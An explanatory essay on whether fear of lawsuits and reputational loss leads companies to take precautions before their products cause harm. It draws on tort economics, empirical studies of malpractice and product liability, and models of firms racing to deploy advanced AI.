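# Do Lawsuits and Scandal Restrain Companies Racing to Deploy Autonomous Systems?

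## What would count as safety produced by fear of lawsuits or scandal?

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, investors, insurers, employees and private lawsuits put on a company, as distinct from the rules a government regulator enforces. The idea that the threat of paying damages deters dangerous conduct became prominent among economists and lawyers around 1970, and critics disputed it almost at once, as Schwartz (1994) recounts in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*. Much of that dispute concerns the total number of accidents. For a new technology, it matters more whether fear of a lawsuit or scandal makes a company careful before its product has hurt anyone.

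Suppose one carmaker holds back an automatic braking system for a year because its lawyers expect lawsuits if the system misses pedestrians at night. A second carmaker sells the same system and rewrites the software after a pedestrian dies. Both companies responded to legal risk and ended up selling a safer car, but only the first acted in time to prevent that death. The first company showed restraint before harm, which is a precaution, delay or withdrawal that a firm chooses before its product has injured anyone.

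Autonomous systems are machines and programs that make decisions in a person's place. They range from driver assistance that keeps a car in its lane to driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, a trade-press article, predicts that future litigants will closely examine the test protocols, algorithms and engineering decisions behind systems that make safety decisions for their users. Most autonomous systems are too new to have a long legal record, so much of the evidence comes from drugs, aircraft, medical devices and ordinary cars, which have one.

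### How a lawsuit reaches a company

A tort is an act or omission that wrongfully harms someone, and liability is the legal duty to pay for that harm. Tort cases are civil, not criminal, and private parties bring them against other parties, as CALI's law-school textbook *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* explains. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings commonly takes about a third. Large cases rarely reach a jury. US federal courts can send thousands of similar claims to one judge for the early stages. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites a figure that nearly 96% of claims grouped this way are dismissed or settled at that stage.

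In an ordinary case the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less than reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) breaks this into four elements: the defendant owed the person a duty, the defendant breached it, the person suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury. Because a suit for damages requires an injury, it comes too late to protect the person who brings it. Such suits can protect people in advance only if companies expect them and change their plans.

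Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. US courts apply a version of this rule to product liability, the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product. The injured person must show that the product was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury. Courts moved quickly towards this standard in the 1960s, and most states had adopted it by the mid-1970s, according to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, a page on the legal information site Justia. The liability extends to manufacturers, sellers and others along the chain of distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). The rule is less severe than its name suggests, because the injured person still has to prove a defect, and courts typically reduce the award when that person's own negligence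 contributed to the accident.

Courts usually award compensation for the victim's loss. In exceptional cases they add punitive damages, money beyond that loss, to punish and deter. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* illustrates the case for punitive damages with the example of a defective bolt. If nobody notices the defect in four accidents out of five, a manufacturer that pays only compensation pays for a fifth of the harm and has too little reason to make better bolts. An award of five times the loss when the defect is noticed would correct this. Critics answer that juries set punitive damages too erratically to guide anyone, so the awards raise costs without making companies more careful.

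Reputational loss is the future profit a firm loses because those it deals with trust it less, not counting fines and damages. It can occur without a judge or proof of causation, but only if people who deal with the firm hear about the danger. Schwartz observed that market pressure on manufacturers typically becomes significant only when the media take up a particular hazard. A pedestrian hit by a car is a third party, someone who is not the carmaker's customer, investor, employee or supplier, so she cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Lawsuits partly make up for this because they can alert customers and regulators to hidden risks.

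Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, can develop standards, issue recalls and ban products in certain circumstances, according to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026). Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, contrasted regulation, which sets rules for everyone beforehand, with tort law, which judges individual cases afterwards. Courts often treat a regulatory standard as a minimum, so a company that met it can still lose in front of a jury. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead a company to go beyond what the regulator requires to meet what a jury might expect.

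### Three conditions

A precaution counts as safety produced by fear of lawsuits or scandal if the company took it before the injury occurred, it went beyond what a regulator required, and there is reason to think the company took it because it expected lawsuits or a loss of trust. Many real safety improvements don't meet all three conditions.

Many safety measures don't count because they came only after someone was harmed. In 1977 a motorist died in a head-on crash on the Pacific Coast Highway in California. Local property owners and the city of Santa Monica had already urged the state to separate the two directions of traffic on that stretch. In 1983 a jury awarded his widow $2.1 million, and days later, Schwartz reports, the state transport department announced a 1,200-foot barrier. The verdict very probably produced the barrier, and the barrier may well have saved lives, but the state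 had heard the warnings and acted only after a death and a jury award.

A precaution that the law already requires is evidence of the effect of regulation. California required bus drivers to take eight hours of training a year, and Santa Monica's bus system chose to require ten, so at most the two extra hours can be attributed to market discipline.

Motive is the hardest condition to check, and it need not be pure. When Schwartz asked risk managers at public agencies why they took precautions, all of them said they wanted both to do the right thing and to avoid liability. The prospect of a suit also helped them win colleagues' support for their proposals. A precaution should therefore count if fear made a difference to the decision. Fear also does not have to work every time. Schwartz rejected the "strong" claim that liability deters as thoroughly as economic models suggest, but accepted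 the "moderate" claim that it deters a significant amount, though considerably less than the models suggest. The moderate claim is the one that matters for restraint before harm.

### Whose first injury?

Timing is more complicated when several firms sell similar products. A company that reacts to its own disaster acts too late to prevent it, but a rival may see that disaster and fix its own design before it hurts anyone.

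Anaesthesia is a good example. Injuries from anaesthetics often led to malpractice claims, and in the mid-1980s doctors at Harvard-affiliated hospitals developed a careful system for monitoring patients, largely because of the threat of liability. Accidents there fell sharply. The American Society of Anesthesiologists then issued guidelines for the whole profession, and many insurers were later able to cut premiums. These changes came too late for the patients whose injuries had led to the earlier claims, but they helped prevent injuries at hospitals that adopted the guidelines before having an accident of their own.

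Galasso and Luo measured how lawsuits affected new products at 45 leading medical device firms between 1995 and 2020. While a firm was fighting a large set of suits over a type of device, which took about seven years on average, its likelihood of applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of that type fell by about 40%. Other firms selling that type of device also slowed down, though by less. Firms making other types, even technologically close ones, did not. Devices that came out during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones. Rivals may have slowed down out of caution or because they were unsure what standard the courts would settle on, so their slowdown is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. For a new technology, the more important finding is that the effect did not spread to other types of device, because the first company to sell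 something unfamiliar has no rivals with a similar product whose lawsuits could warn it.

A disaster may still frighten people in distant industries. Justia's *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence* accepts that asbestos suits could have warned makers of other products, but adds that further suits add little to that warning once everyone knows the example. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter*, ask whether the tobacco settlement of the late 1990s, worth at least $206 billion over 25 years, scared other corporations away from misleading the public about harm and addiction. The later litigation over opioid painkillers gives reason to doubt that it did.

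### More care, delay, exit and concealment

A company that fears a suit can take more care, delay, leave the market or hide the danger. The Conference Board, a business research group, asked chief executives in 1988 what their companies had done, and separated responses to liability they had actually experienced from responses to liability they only anticipated. These are the shares of companies reporting each response, as Schwartz gives them:

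| Response | After actual liability | In anticipation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved product warnings | 47% | 21% |
| Discontinued product lines | 36% | 11% |
| Improved safety of products | 35% | 19% |
| Redesigned products | 33% | 13% |
| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |

Nearly a fifth of companies said they had made products safer because of suits they expected. But every kind of response was more common after real experience of suits, usually by a factor of two or three. These figures are uncertain because only about 270 of 2,000 executives replied, and a company might expect suits because its product had already injured someone.

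Supporters of liability hope it will make companies more careful, and it can do so even in a heavily regulated industry. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), an aircraft engineer credited liability with drawing more attention to how parts fail and how aircraft withstand crashes, even though the industry's safety rules already filled a series of books.

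Fear of lawsuits can make a company delay a launch for more testing, which is restraint, or delay a repair, which is the opposite. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, a car engineer's account, Castaing (1994) argued that manufacturers may introduce improvements slowly because a jury could take a quick change as an admission that the old design was faulty.

Leaving a market, or never entering it, is more drastic. The chemical company Monsanto developed an insulation material that could have replaced asbestos but decided not to sell it, calling it a very good product and blaming the excesses of the liability system. The US Environmental Protection Agency had identified the material as a possible carcinogen, perhaps especially dangerous to workers previously exposed to asbestos. By Monsanto's account, this was restraint before harm, but nobody knows whether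 it made anyone safer, and Schwartz could not tell whether the decision had served the public. Leaving a market can also do damage further along the supply chain. Galasso and Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* that innovation in medical implants fell steeply when US suppliers of the polymers used in them faced a sudden rise in liability risk.

Concealing a danger lowers a company's chance of losing a lawsuit but doesn't reduce the danger. For a while, it is hard to tell a company that hides a danger from one that has none. A company may also avoid safety research altogether, in case the results are used in court. Castaing imagined an engineer who writes a memo proposing antilock brakes that pulse 20 times a second instead of five. The memo is good engineering, but an opposing lawyer could show it to a jury as proof that the company knew its current brakes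 were deficient. If she learns not to write such ideas down, fear of liability has made the company less able to find its own mistakes.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

No one sues over an accident that a precaution prevented, so the main benefit of liability, as Justia points out, does not appear in data on trials and settlements. Accident rates also leave out products that cautious firms never launched.

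People mostly remember the cases in which fear of a lawsuit failed to make a company careful. Hundreds of US appeal rulings have upheld verdicts against careless manufacturers. One in 1975 concerned the "Golfing Gizmo", a practice device that was labelled completely safe but could send the ball back into an unskilled golfer. Such cases show that liability does not deter every manufacturer, but not how many others changed a design because they were worried about being sued. Business groups' favourite stories, about good products that lawyers stopped, are no more representative. Rose-Ackerman warned against basing policy on either kind of anecdote, and gave the example of doctors who complain of an avalanche of malpractice suits when only about one malpractice injury in ten leads to a suit.

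Asking companies about their motives introduces another bias, since firms tend to describe those motives favourably. Castaing wrote that car engineers care about safety because their own families ride in the cars, and that lawsuits mostly get in the way. He may have been right, but he belonged to the industry that pays the damages. Even careful surveys disagree. Jones and Hunziker (1994) note in *Overview and Perspectives* that the Conference Board surveyed risk managers in 1987 and found that product liability had little effect on US business, then surveyed chief executives a year later and reached the opposite conclusion. In 1983 the research institute RAND published interviews with nine large manufacturers and concluded that liability strongly influenced product design. When Schwartz read the interviews, he found that liability had significantly improved design safety at only one of the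 nine, and that regulation and reputation featured prominently. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, as when an executive who dislikes product liability admits that it led to safer designs.

Accident statistics avoid the problem of motive but have not settled whether liability deters. Van Rooij and Brownlee examined reviews of the research on several kinds of liability and found them inconclusive for every kind except company directors' liability to their shareholders. They called for research on how the people who make risky decisions perceive the threat of liability.

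Researchers can also use natural experiments, comparing firms affected by a change in law or circumstance with firms that were not. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not bring certain state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's most rigorous review. If manufacturers had been holding back risky devices for fear of such claims, more of those devices should have appeared after the ruling. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) reports that approvals in high-risk categories did rise relative to approvals in low-risk ones. This evidence of earlier restraint comes from what firms did, not how they explained it, but it doesn't show whether the missing devices would have hurt patients or helped them.

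## Why should lawsuits and lost reputation prevent harm, and when do they fail?

Economists use a simple model of accidents to explain how a lawsuit that may never happen can change what a company does today. The company chooses how much to spend on care, an amount written x. The more it spends, the lower the chance of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm worth H. The expected cost to society is the money spent on care plus the harm multiplied by its probability:

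x + p(x)H

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm (1 + p′(x)H = 0). A company that nobody can sue pays only x, so it spends too little on care. Strict liability adds p(x)H to the company's own costs, so a company that only maximizes profit will choose the level of care that is best for society.

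Suppose a company is about to sell a delivery robot, and there is a 10% chance that a software fault will cause $1bn of harm. A $30m testing programme would cut that chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm from $100m to $20m. A company that expects to pay for all the harm will spend the $30m to save an expected $80m, and will do so before the robot has hurt anyone.

This result holds only if the company knows the probabilities, courts measure the harm correctly, and every victim sues, wins and collects without delay. The company must also have enough money to pay the damages, and the test must cost it nothing beyond the $30m.

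A negligence rule also leads the company to test. If courts regard testing as reasonable care, a company that skips the test expects to pay $100m in damages, while one that runs it pays only the $30m. But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to sell the robot at all. Even with the test, the robot costs society $50m ($30m for testing plus $20m in remaining expected harm). Under strict liability the company bears the full $50m, but under negligence it bears only the $30m, so it would launch a robot worth $40m and leave society $10m worse off. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that under negligence, careful companies don't pay for the accidents they still cause, so they take on too much risky activity.

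### When victims don't sue, or collect years later

Suppose the robot company expects to pay only half the time, because some victims never trace their injuries to the software and others cannot prove their case. The test now saves the company $40m, which is still more than the $30m it costs. But if payment also comes six years after the company decides whether to test, that $40m is worth only about $23m today at 10% interest. The company then skips the test, even though the robot is as dangerous as before.

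Courts could in principle add punitive damages to make up for victims who never collect, and interest to make up for delay. But to set punitive damages correctly, a court has to know roughly how many victims go uncompensated, which is difficult with a new technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

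A regulator could order companies to test their systems instead of relying on lawsuits to prevent harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the government does. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when they might never be sued. Liability also often costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators must also check companies that would never have had one. Shavell concluded that liability suits the ordinary accidents that tort law usually handles, but that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation as well.

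The robot company's engineers probably know more about its software than any official does, which favours liability. But the company may never be sued or may run out of money, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) formalises this argument and finds that neither is better in general and that using both is usually best. Regulators lack information, so they require the wrong amount of care, while companies that may never pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care.

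Courts make mistakes too, which can discourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer modelled errors by both courts and regulators, and found that replacing lawsuits entirely with regulation may be better when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm that too little precaution could cause.

### When the company cannot pay for the harm

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

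Suppose the robot company has $300m in assets and is fully and immediately liable. The test reduces its chance of losing $300m by eight percentage points, which is worth $24m. That is less than the test's $30m cost, so the company doesn't test. The test would pay for itself only if the company had at least $375m in assets. The company still wouldn't test if the fault could cause $10bn of harm instead of $1bn, because the test would be worth $800m to society but still only $24m to the company.

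Shavell showed that a negligence rule partly solves this problem. A company that tests is free from liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it is only less likely to have to pay. For a robot company with $350m, testing would save $28m under strict liability, too little to justify the test, but $35m under negligence, which is enough. With less than $300m, the company would skip the test under either rule.

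Companies with few assets may also start projects they should avoid. Shavell imagined an electric utility with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility ignores most of the possible harm when deciding whether to build, because it could never pay for it.

These results assume that the owners lose the company's assets and nothing more. Besides compulsory insurance, Shavell considered several ways to change that. A law could require a minimum level of assets, but this would keep small firms out of the market even if they could pay for the harm they are likely to do, though not for the worst case. Courts could make a parent company pay, which helps if the parent has money and can control its subsidiary. The threat of prison might deter managers who would risk the company, though criminal punishment is expensive for society. Safety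 regulation can force the company to test, but the company still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may launch products that do more harm than good.

### What a good reputation is worth

A company may behave well even if nobody can sue it, because it could lose customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyzes a market where customers can punish a company for breaking a promise of high quality only by refusing to buy again. A company that secretly cuts quality saves money once but loses later sales, so it keeps its promise if the future profits from those sales are worth more today than the one-time saving.

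Klein and Leffler found that the threat of a lost reputation fails to prevent cheating in a perfectly competitive market, even if every customer hears about the cheating immediately. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest company has no extra profit to lose. Customers who want reliable quality have to pay more than the product costs to make, because the extra profit gives the company a reason to stay honest.

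Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how much more. Write c(q) for the cost of making a product of quality q, c(q₀) for the cost of the worst product the law allows, and r for the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. The price has to be

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Suppose a safe robot costs $10,000 to build, the worst legal one costs $6,000, and the interest rate is 10%. A company that sells the worst robot as a safe one saves $4,000 once but loses its profit on future sales. The price must be $10,400 to deter this, because an extra $400 on every future sale is also worth $4,000 today. If a stricter minimum standard raised the cost of the worst legal robot to $8,000, the extra profit would only need to be $200.

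Safety is harder to protect this way than most kinds of quality. An earlier version of the paper, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives safety features as an example of what customers may be unable to judge even after buying. Customers can taste a bad hamburger, but an untested robot with a 10% chance of disaster will probably seem fine. If customers have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing bad quality each time, the extra profit has to be ten times larger, $4,000 per robot. Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) showed more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

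Suppose, though, that a disaster would certainly cost the robot company $500m in future profits because customers would no longer trust it. The test cuts the chance of disaster by eight percentage points, so it saves an expected $40m of those profits. The company with only $300m in assets would not run the test to avoid damages alone, but it now expects to save $64m ($24m in damages and $40m in future profits) and therefore runs it.

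The threat of a lost reputation only works if customers learn whose robot caused the harm and care about injuries to pedestrians as well as to themselves. Klein and Leffler observed that if customers can't tell which company made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the company responsible bears only part of the loss. Share prices give some idea of how large these losses are.

### When testing means losing a race

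Suppose the test takes long enough for a rival to launch first and take $60m of profit. Testing then costs the company $90m and saves it $80m in damages, so even a rich company that would pay for every injury skips the test. For society, the test is still worth doing unless customers lose more than $50m by waiting, because most of the $60m goes to the rival rather than being lost. Liability makes the company count the harm it does to others, but the company still counts profits that would merely move to someone else as a loss.

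If the $500m of future trust is also at stake, the company tests again, because testing now saves it $120m. The same reputation would not be enough for the company with $300m in assets, which would save only $64m by testing, or for one that pays damages half the time and six years late, which would save about $63m. In a race, several weaknesses that would each be manageable alone can together lead a company not to test.

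Ordinary competition does not necessarily weaken liability. In traditional economic models, how competitive a market is has surprisingly little connection to how well liability works, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). One exception is safety research that a company has to pay for before it sells anything. If five robot companies split the market equally and each would save only $16m in damages by running its own $30m test, none would run it, although a single test shared by all five would be well worth the cost.

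Competition can even increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled several firms that buy access to the same AI system, such as travel agencies using a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation, so a safer chatbot is cheaper to run and helps the agency win business from its rivals. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The AI supplier may spend too little, because the agencies receive part of the benefit. Making the supplier liable for accidents gives similar results. The model covers frequent, minor errors that quickly hurt the firms that make them, and leaves out catastrophes.

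The danger is greater when finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

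Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it wins it now runs a higher risk of disaster. These two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

With two teams, and with μ and enmity e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. If two teams at the original enmity know their own or each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team chooses a lower safety level when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

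This model doesn't include lawsuits. But if a disaster forced the winner of the two-team race to pay a penalty equal to the value of the prize, the same arithmetic shows that both teams would choose complete safety. A large enough penalty can therefore stop this kind of race, if the winner can pay it.

People may be less careful than such calculations suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even at the highest private risk tested, and those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. An experimental game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a company losing a race will respond calmly to the risk of paying damages.

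### When a disaster would hurt every competitor

One might expect companies to be more careful if a disaster would ruin them all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not be. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Deploying it costs I, and a safe AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both rivals lose D. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

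first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other: −(1 − π)D

If two rivals are equally safe, each faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. With a 90% chance of safety and a cost of $10bn, either rival would rush to deploy an AGI worth just over $11bn, even if failure would cost each of them $1 trillion. A company that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as the potential disaster gets larger.

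The result assumes that waiting makes no difference, because the rival will deploy anyway, with the same probability of causing the same disaster. Liability changes this, since only the company that deployed the AGI has to pay damages. Tan found that a liability of 2D, the combined loss of both rivals, would stop them from deploying when they expect to lose by it. But a company almost certainly couldn't pay a $2 trillion bill, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts left. Tan replies that small and large disasters have the same underlying cause, and a company can't know in advance which it will get, so the threat of paying for a survivable one should still make it careful. That is a good reason to think liability would help, but the company's assets limit how much.

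In other models, a company can respond to its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop for good, where a disaster would end the profits of both. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. When each can immediately see the other stop, both stop by the point where the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit. If they see it only after a delay, or if neither trusts the other to be rational, they may continue until the disaster happens.

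More information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies that learn a rival has stopped can stop in return. It makes the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice.

Liability could make it easier for companies to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can pause and restart while safety research catches up, and a disaster costs them only their own profits. Even so, if the danger is great enough, it no longer makes sense for both to race at full speed forever. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would hold back in more situations if they also bore some of society's losses, as liability would require. Hiding new capabilities from rivals makes restraint harder, because it lets a company build a bigger lead before anyone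 can react.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three AI companies competing for a prize to estimate how much each cause of racing matters. Each company considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all three. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the competition for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

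Liability leaves the prize in place, but removing either cause helps a great deal because the two make each other worse. Gan's figures imply that if each company had to count all the danger it created for the three of them, that alone would close roughly 60% of the gap, or about 80% if racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe. Liability would achieve this only if the companies expected to pay, and even the common rule leaves out everyone outside the three companies.

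## Do accident rates fall when firms face more liability?

Most natural experiments on liability use changes in the law. Since the 1970s, most US states have passed laws that limit lawsuits. If the fear of paying damages prevents accidents, accidents should become more common after such a law takes effect. Most of the studies in van Rooij and Brownlee's survey work this way, so they test what happens when liability falls, not when it rises. They mostly concern doctors and drivers, who have enough accidents for researchers to count.

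### Drivers whom nobody can sue

Several US states, Quebec and New Zealand have replaced many lawsuits over car crashes with no-fault insurance, which pays victims part of their losses whoever caused the crash. The driver at fault is no longer liable. Six of the studies that van Rooij and Brownlee cover found that fatal accidents then became 2% to 15% more common. Five found no effect, including the one that examined the widest range of accidents.

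Van Rooij and Brownlee call this evidence mixed, but none of the studies found that no-fault insurance made roads safer. If liability did not affect how people drive, a few studies would probably have found a fall in deaths by chance. The pattern fits a small deterrent effect better than none, though journals may also have been more willing to publish striking results.

### Caps on what patients can win

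Many states cap the money an injured patient can win for pain and suffering, which is awarded on top of medical bills and lost wages. Inflation can tighten a cap without any new law. California's $250,000 cap would have reached $1.257 million by the end of 2021 if it had kept up with inflation, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022).

Eight studies in van Rooij and Brownlee's survey tested whether care got worse after such caps, and six found no link. One found fewer deaths among heart patients aged 45 to 65. The last, Currie and MacLeod's study of US births between 1989 and 2001, found that preventable complications of labour rose after caps. Van Rooij and Brownlee wrongly report this as a 6% fall, while Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, correctly report a rise.

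*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides stronger evidence that caps make hospitals more dangerous. An earlier version of the study, described by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom on the website Jotwell, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not. Preventable injuries to hospital patients rose by 10% to 15% in the five states, but deaths did not clearly rise, which may explain why earlier studies that counted only deaths found no effect. Injuries also rose gradually, so research on the first years after a cap could have missed the increase. The injury figures came from hospital billing records, which leave out many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accepted that some other change in those states might have caused the increase.

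Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied a more drastic limit on liability. Doctors on US military bases are immune from malpractice suits by active-duty patients, but the military health system also treats similar patients who can sue. Immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, so doctors evidently do respond to the threat of a suit. But when Frakes and Gruber looked at births, they found no evidence that immunity harmed mothers or babies. Some of the extra care doctors gave for fear of lawsuits may not have helped their patients.

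Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on pain and suffering damages generally reduce treatment without making patients worse off. Their work was funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members patients might sue. Outside obstetrics, the better-designed studies they list include two that found improvements after caps, two that found more harm, and several that found no clear effect. Mello and colleagues also found no significant link between greater liability risk and better care, according to *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*.

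Changing what the law demands of doctors may matter more than changing how much they pay in damages. Using data on damage caps, Frakes and Jena estimated in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. But in one of the few tests of stricter liability, when the law raised the standard that doctors had to meet, preventable complications of childbirth fell in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where care was already good.

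### Why "inconclusive" does not mean "no effect"

A study may find no statistically significant effect because liability has no effect, or because the study is too imprecise to detect one. Suppose a cap on damages causes 4% more serious injuries, but injuries in each state often rise or fall by 10% a year for unrelated reasons. A researcher with data on a few states over a few years will probably report no significant effect, even if the cap caused hundreds of serious injuries.

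Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that telling these two possibilities apart is difficult and often subjective, particularly in studies of state laws. Their warning also applies to their own conclusion that caps do not harm patients. Rare accidents are especially hard to study, and researchers may need to pool many patients and types of injury to detect any deterrent effect.

Some laws may also have barely changed doctors' legal risk, and a cap that does not change what doctors expect to pay cannot be used to test whether they respond to liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio list 13 findings from the better-designed studies on how caps or tort reform in general affected that risk. Ten showed a reduction and three showed no clear change.

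The usual statistical method has another problem. States limited lawsuits in different years, and the method partly compares states that acted late with states that had already acted. This can give misleading results if the effect of a limit grows over time. Economists have only recently understood the problem, and few of the malpractice studies correct for it.

### What lawsuits add to markets and regulators

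Studies of manufacturers are fewer and older. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) used them in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* to argue that product liability often adds little to the safety of widely sold products. Customers already avoid products they think are dangerous, and journalists and regulators pay attention to products that millions of people use. Liability improves safety only if it leads manufacturers to take precautions they would not take under these pressures alone.

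Buyers can push firms to make products safer. Carmakers, for example, began fitting electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before US rules required it, partly because buyers wanted it. Liability might matter more for a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If neither buyers nor regulators understand the shield's value, a manufacturer may fit it only for fear of a lawsuit. But for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell therefore doubted that product liability was worth its cost where markets and regulators were already strong.

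George Priest examined US accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, when product liability lawsuits increased greatly, and found no discernible effect on accidents. But his figures included accidents that had nothing to do with defective products. If defects caused 5% of all accidents and lawsuits prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 1%, which would be easy to miss.

John Graham used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to study US motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988. More liability went with slightly more deaths, but the difference could easily have been chance, and Graham concluded that any benefit was too small to detect in national figures. He measured liability crudely, by counting cases in a legal database that concerned how well cars protected people in a crash.

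Graham also investigated five safety problems in detail, involving the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. The Pinto's tank could explode in a crash. After the explosions became news, the federal car safety regulator opened an investigation and introduced stricter fuel tank standards in 1977. Ford also modified older Pintos that the new standards did not cover, even though a jury might have taken this as an admission of guilt.

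Across the five cases, Graham found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to concern about their reputation with customers. Liability often contributed and sometimes brought an improvement sooner, but he thought every improvement would eventually have happened without it. None of these pressures made the early Pintos safe, because customers and regulators reacted only after fuel tanks had exploded.

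Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, objected that Polinsky and Shavell demanded much stronger proof that liability works than that markets or regulators do. Markets can be slow; for example, defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits also alert customers and regulators to dangers, so both might do less to keep products safe if nobody could sue.

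Goldberg and Zipursky's most important objection was that the studies tested only whether products became safer when courts added liability for defects. People injured by products could already sue for negligence before the 1960s, so the studies did not test how safe products would be if nobody could sue.

In their reply, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell denied wanting to abolish liability for every widely sold product. They pointed out that Goldberg and Zipursky had cited no study showing that product liability reduced accidents. They also argued that if negligence suits had made companies careful, the stricter rule should have made them even more careful, yet accident rates had not responded to it, either for cars or in the studies of small aircraft and childhood vaccines.

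This last argument is weaker than it looks, because in the simple economic model of accidents, a company that can afford to pay takes the same care under negligence as under strict liability. Accident rates may therefore not fall when courts switch from one to the other, even if both rules deter strongly. But lawsuits also rose sharply, which should have made companies more careful if they had previously expected to escape paying. So the studies give good reason to doubt that the extra lawsuits of the 1970s and 1980s did much to reduce accidents, but little reason to think that products would be as safe if nobody could sue.

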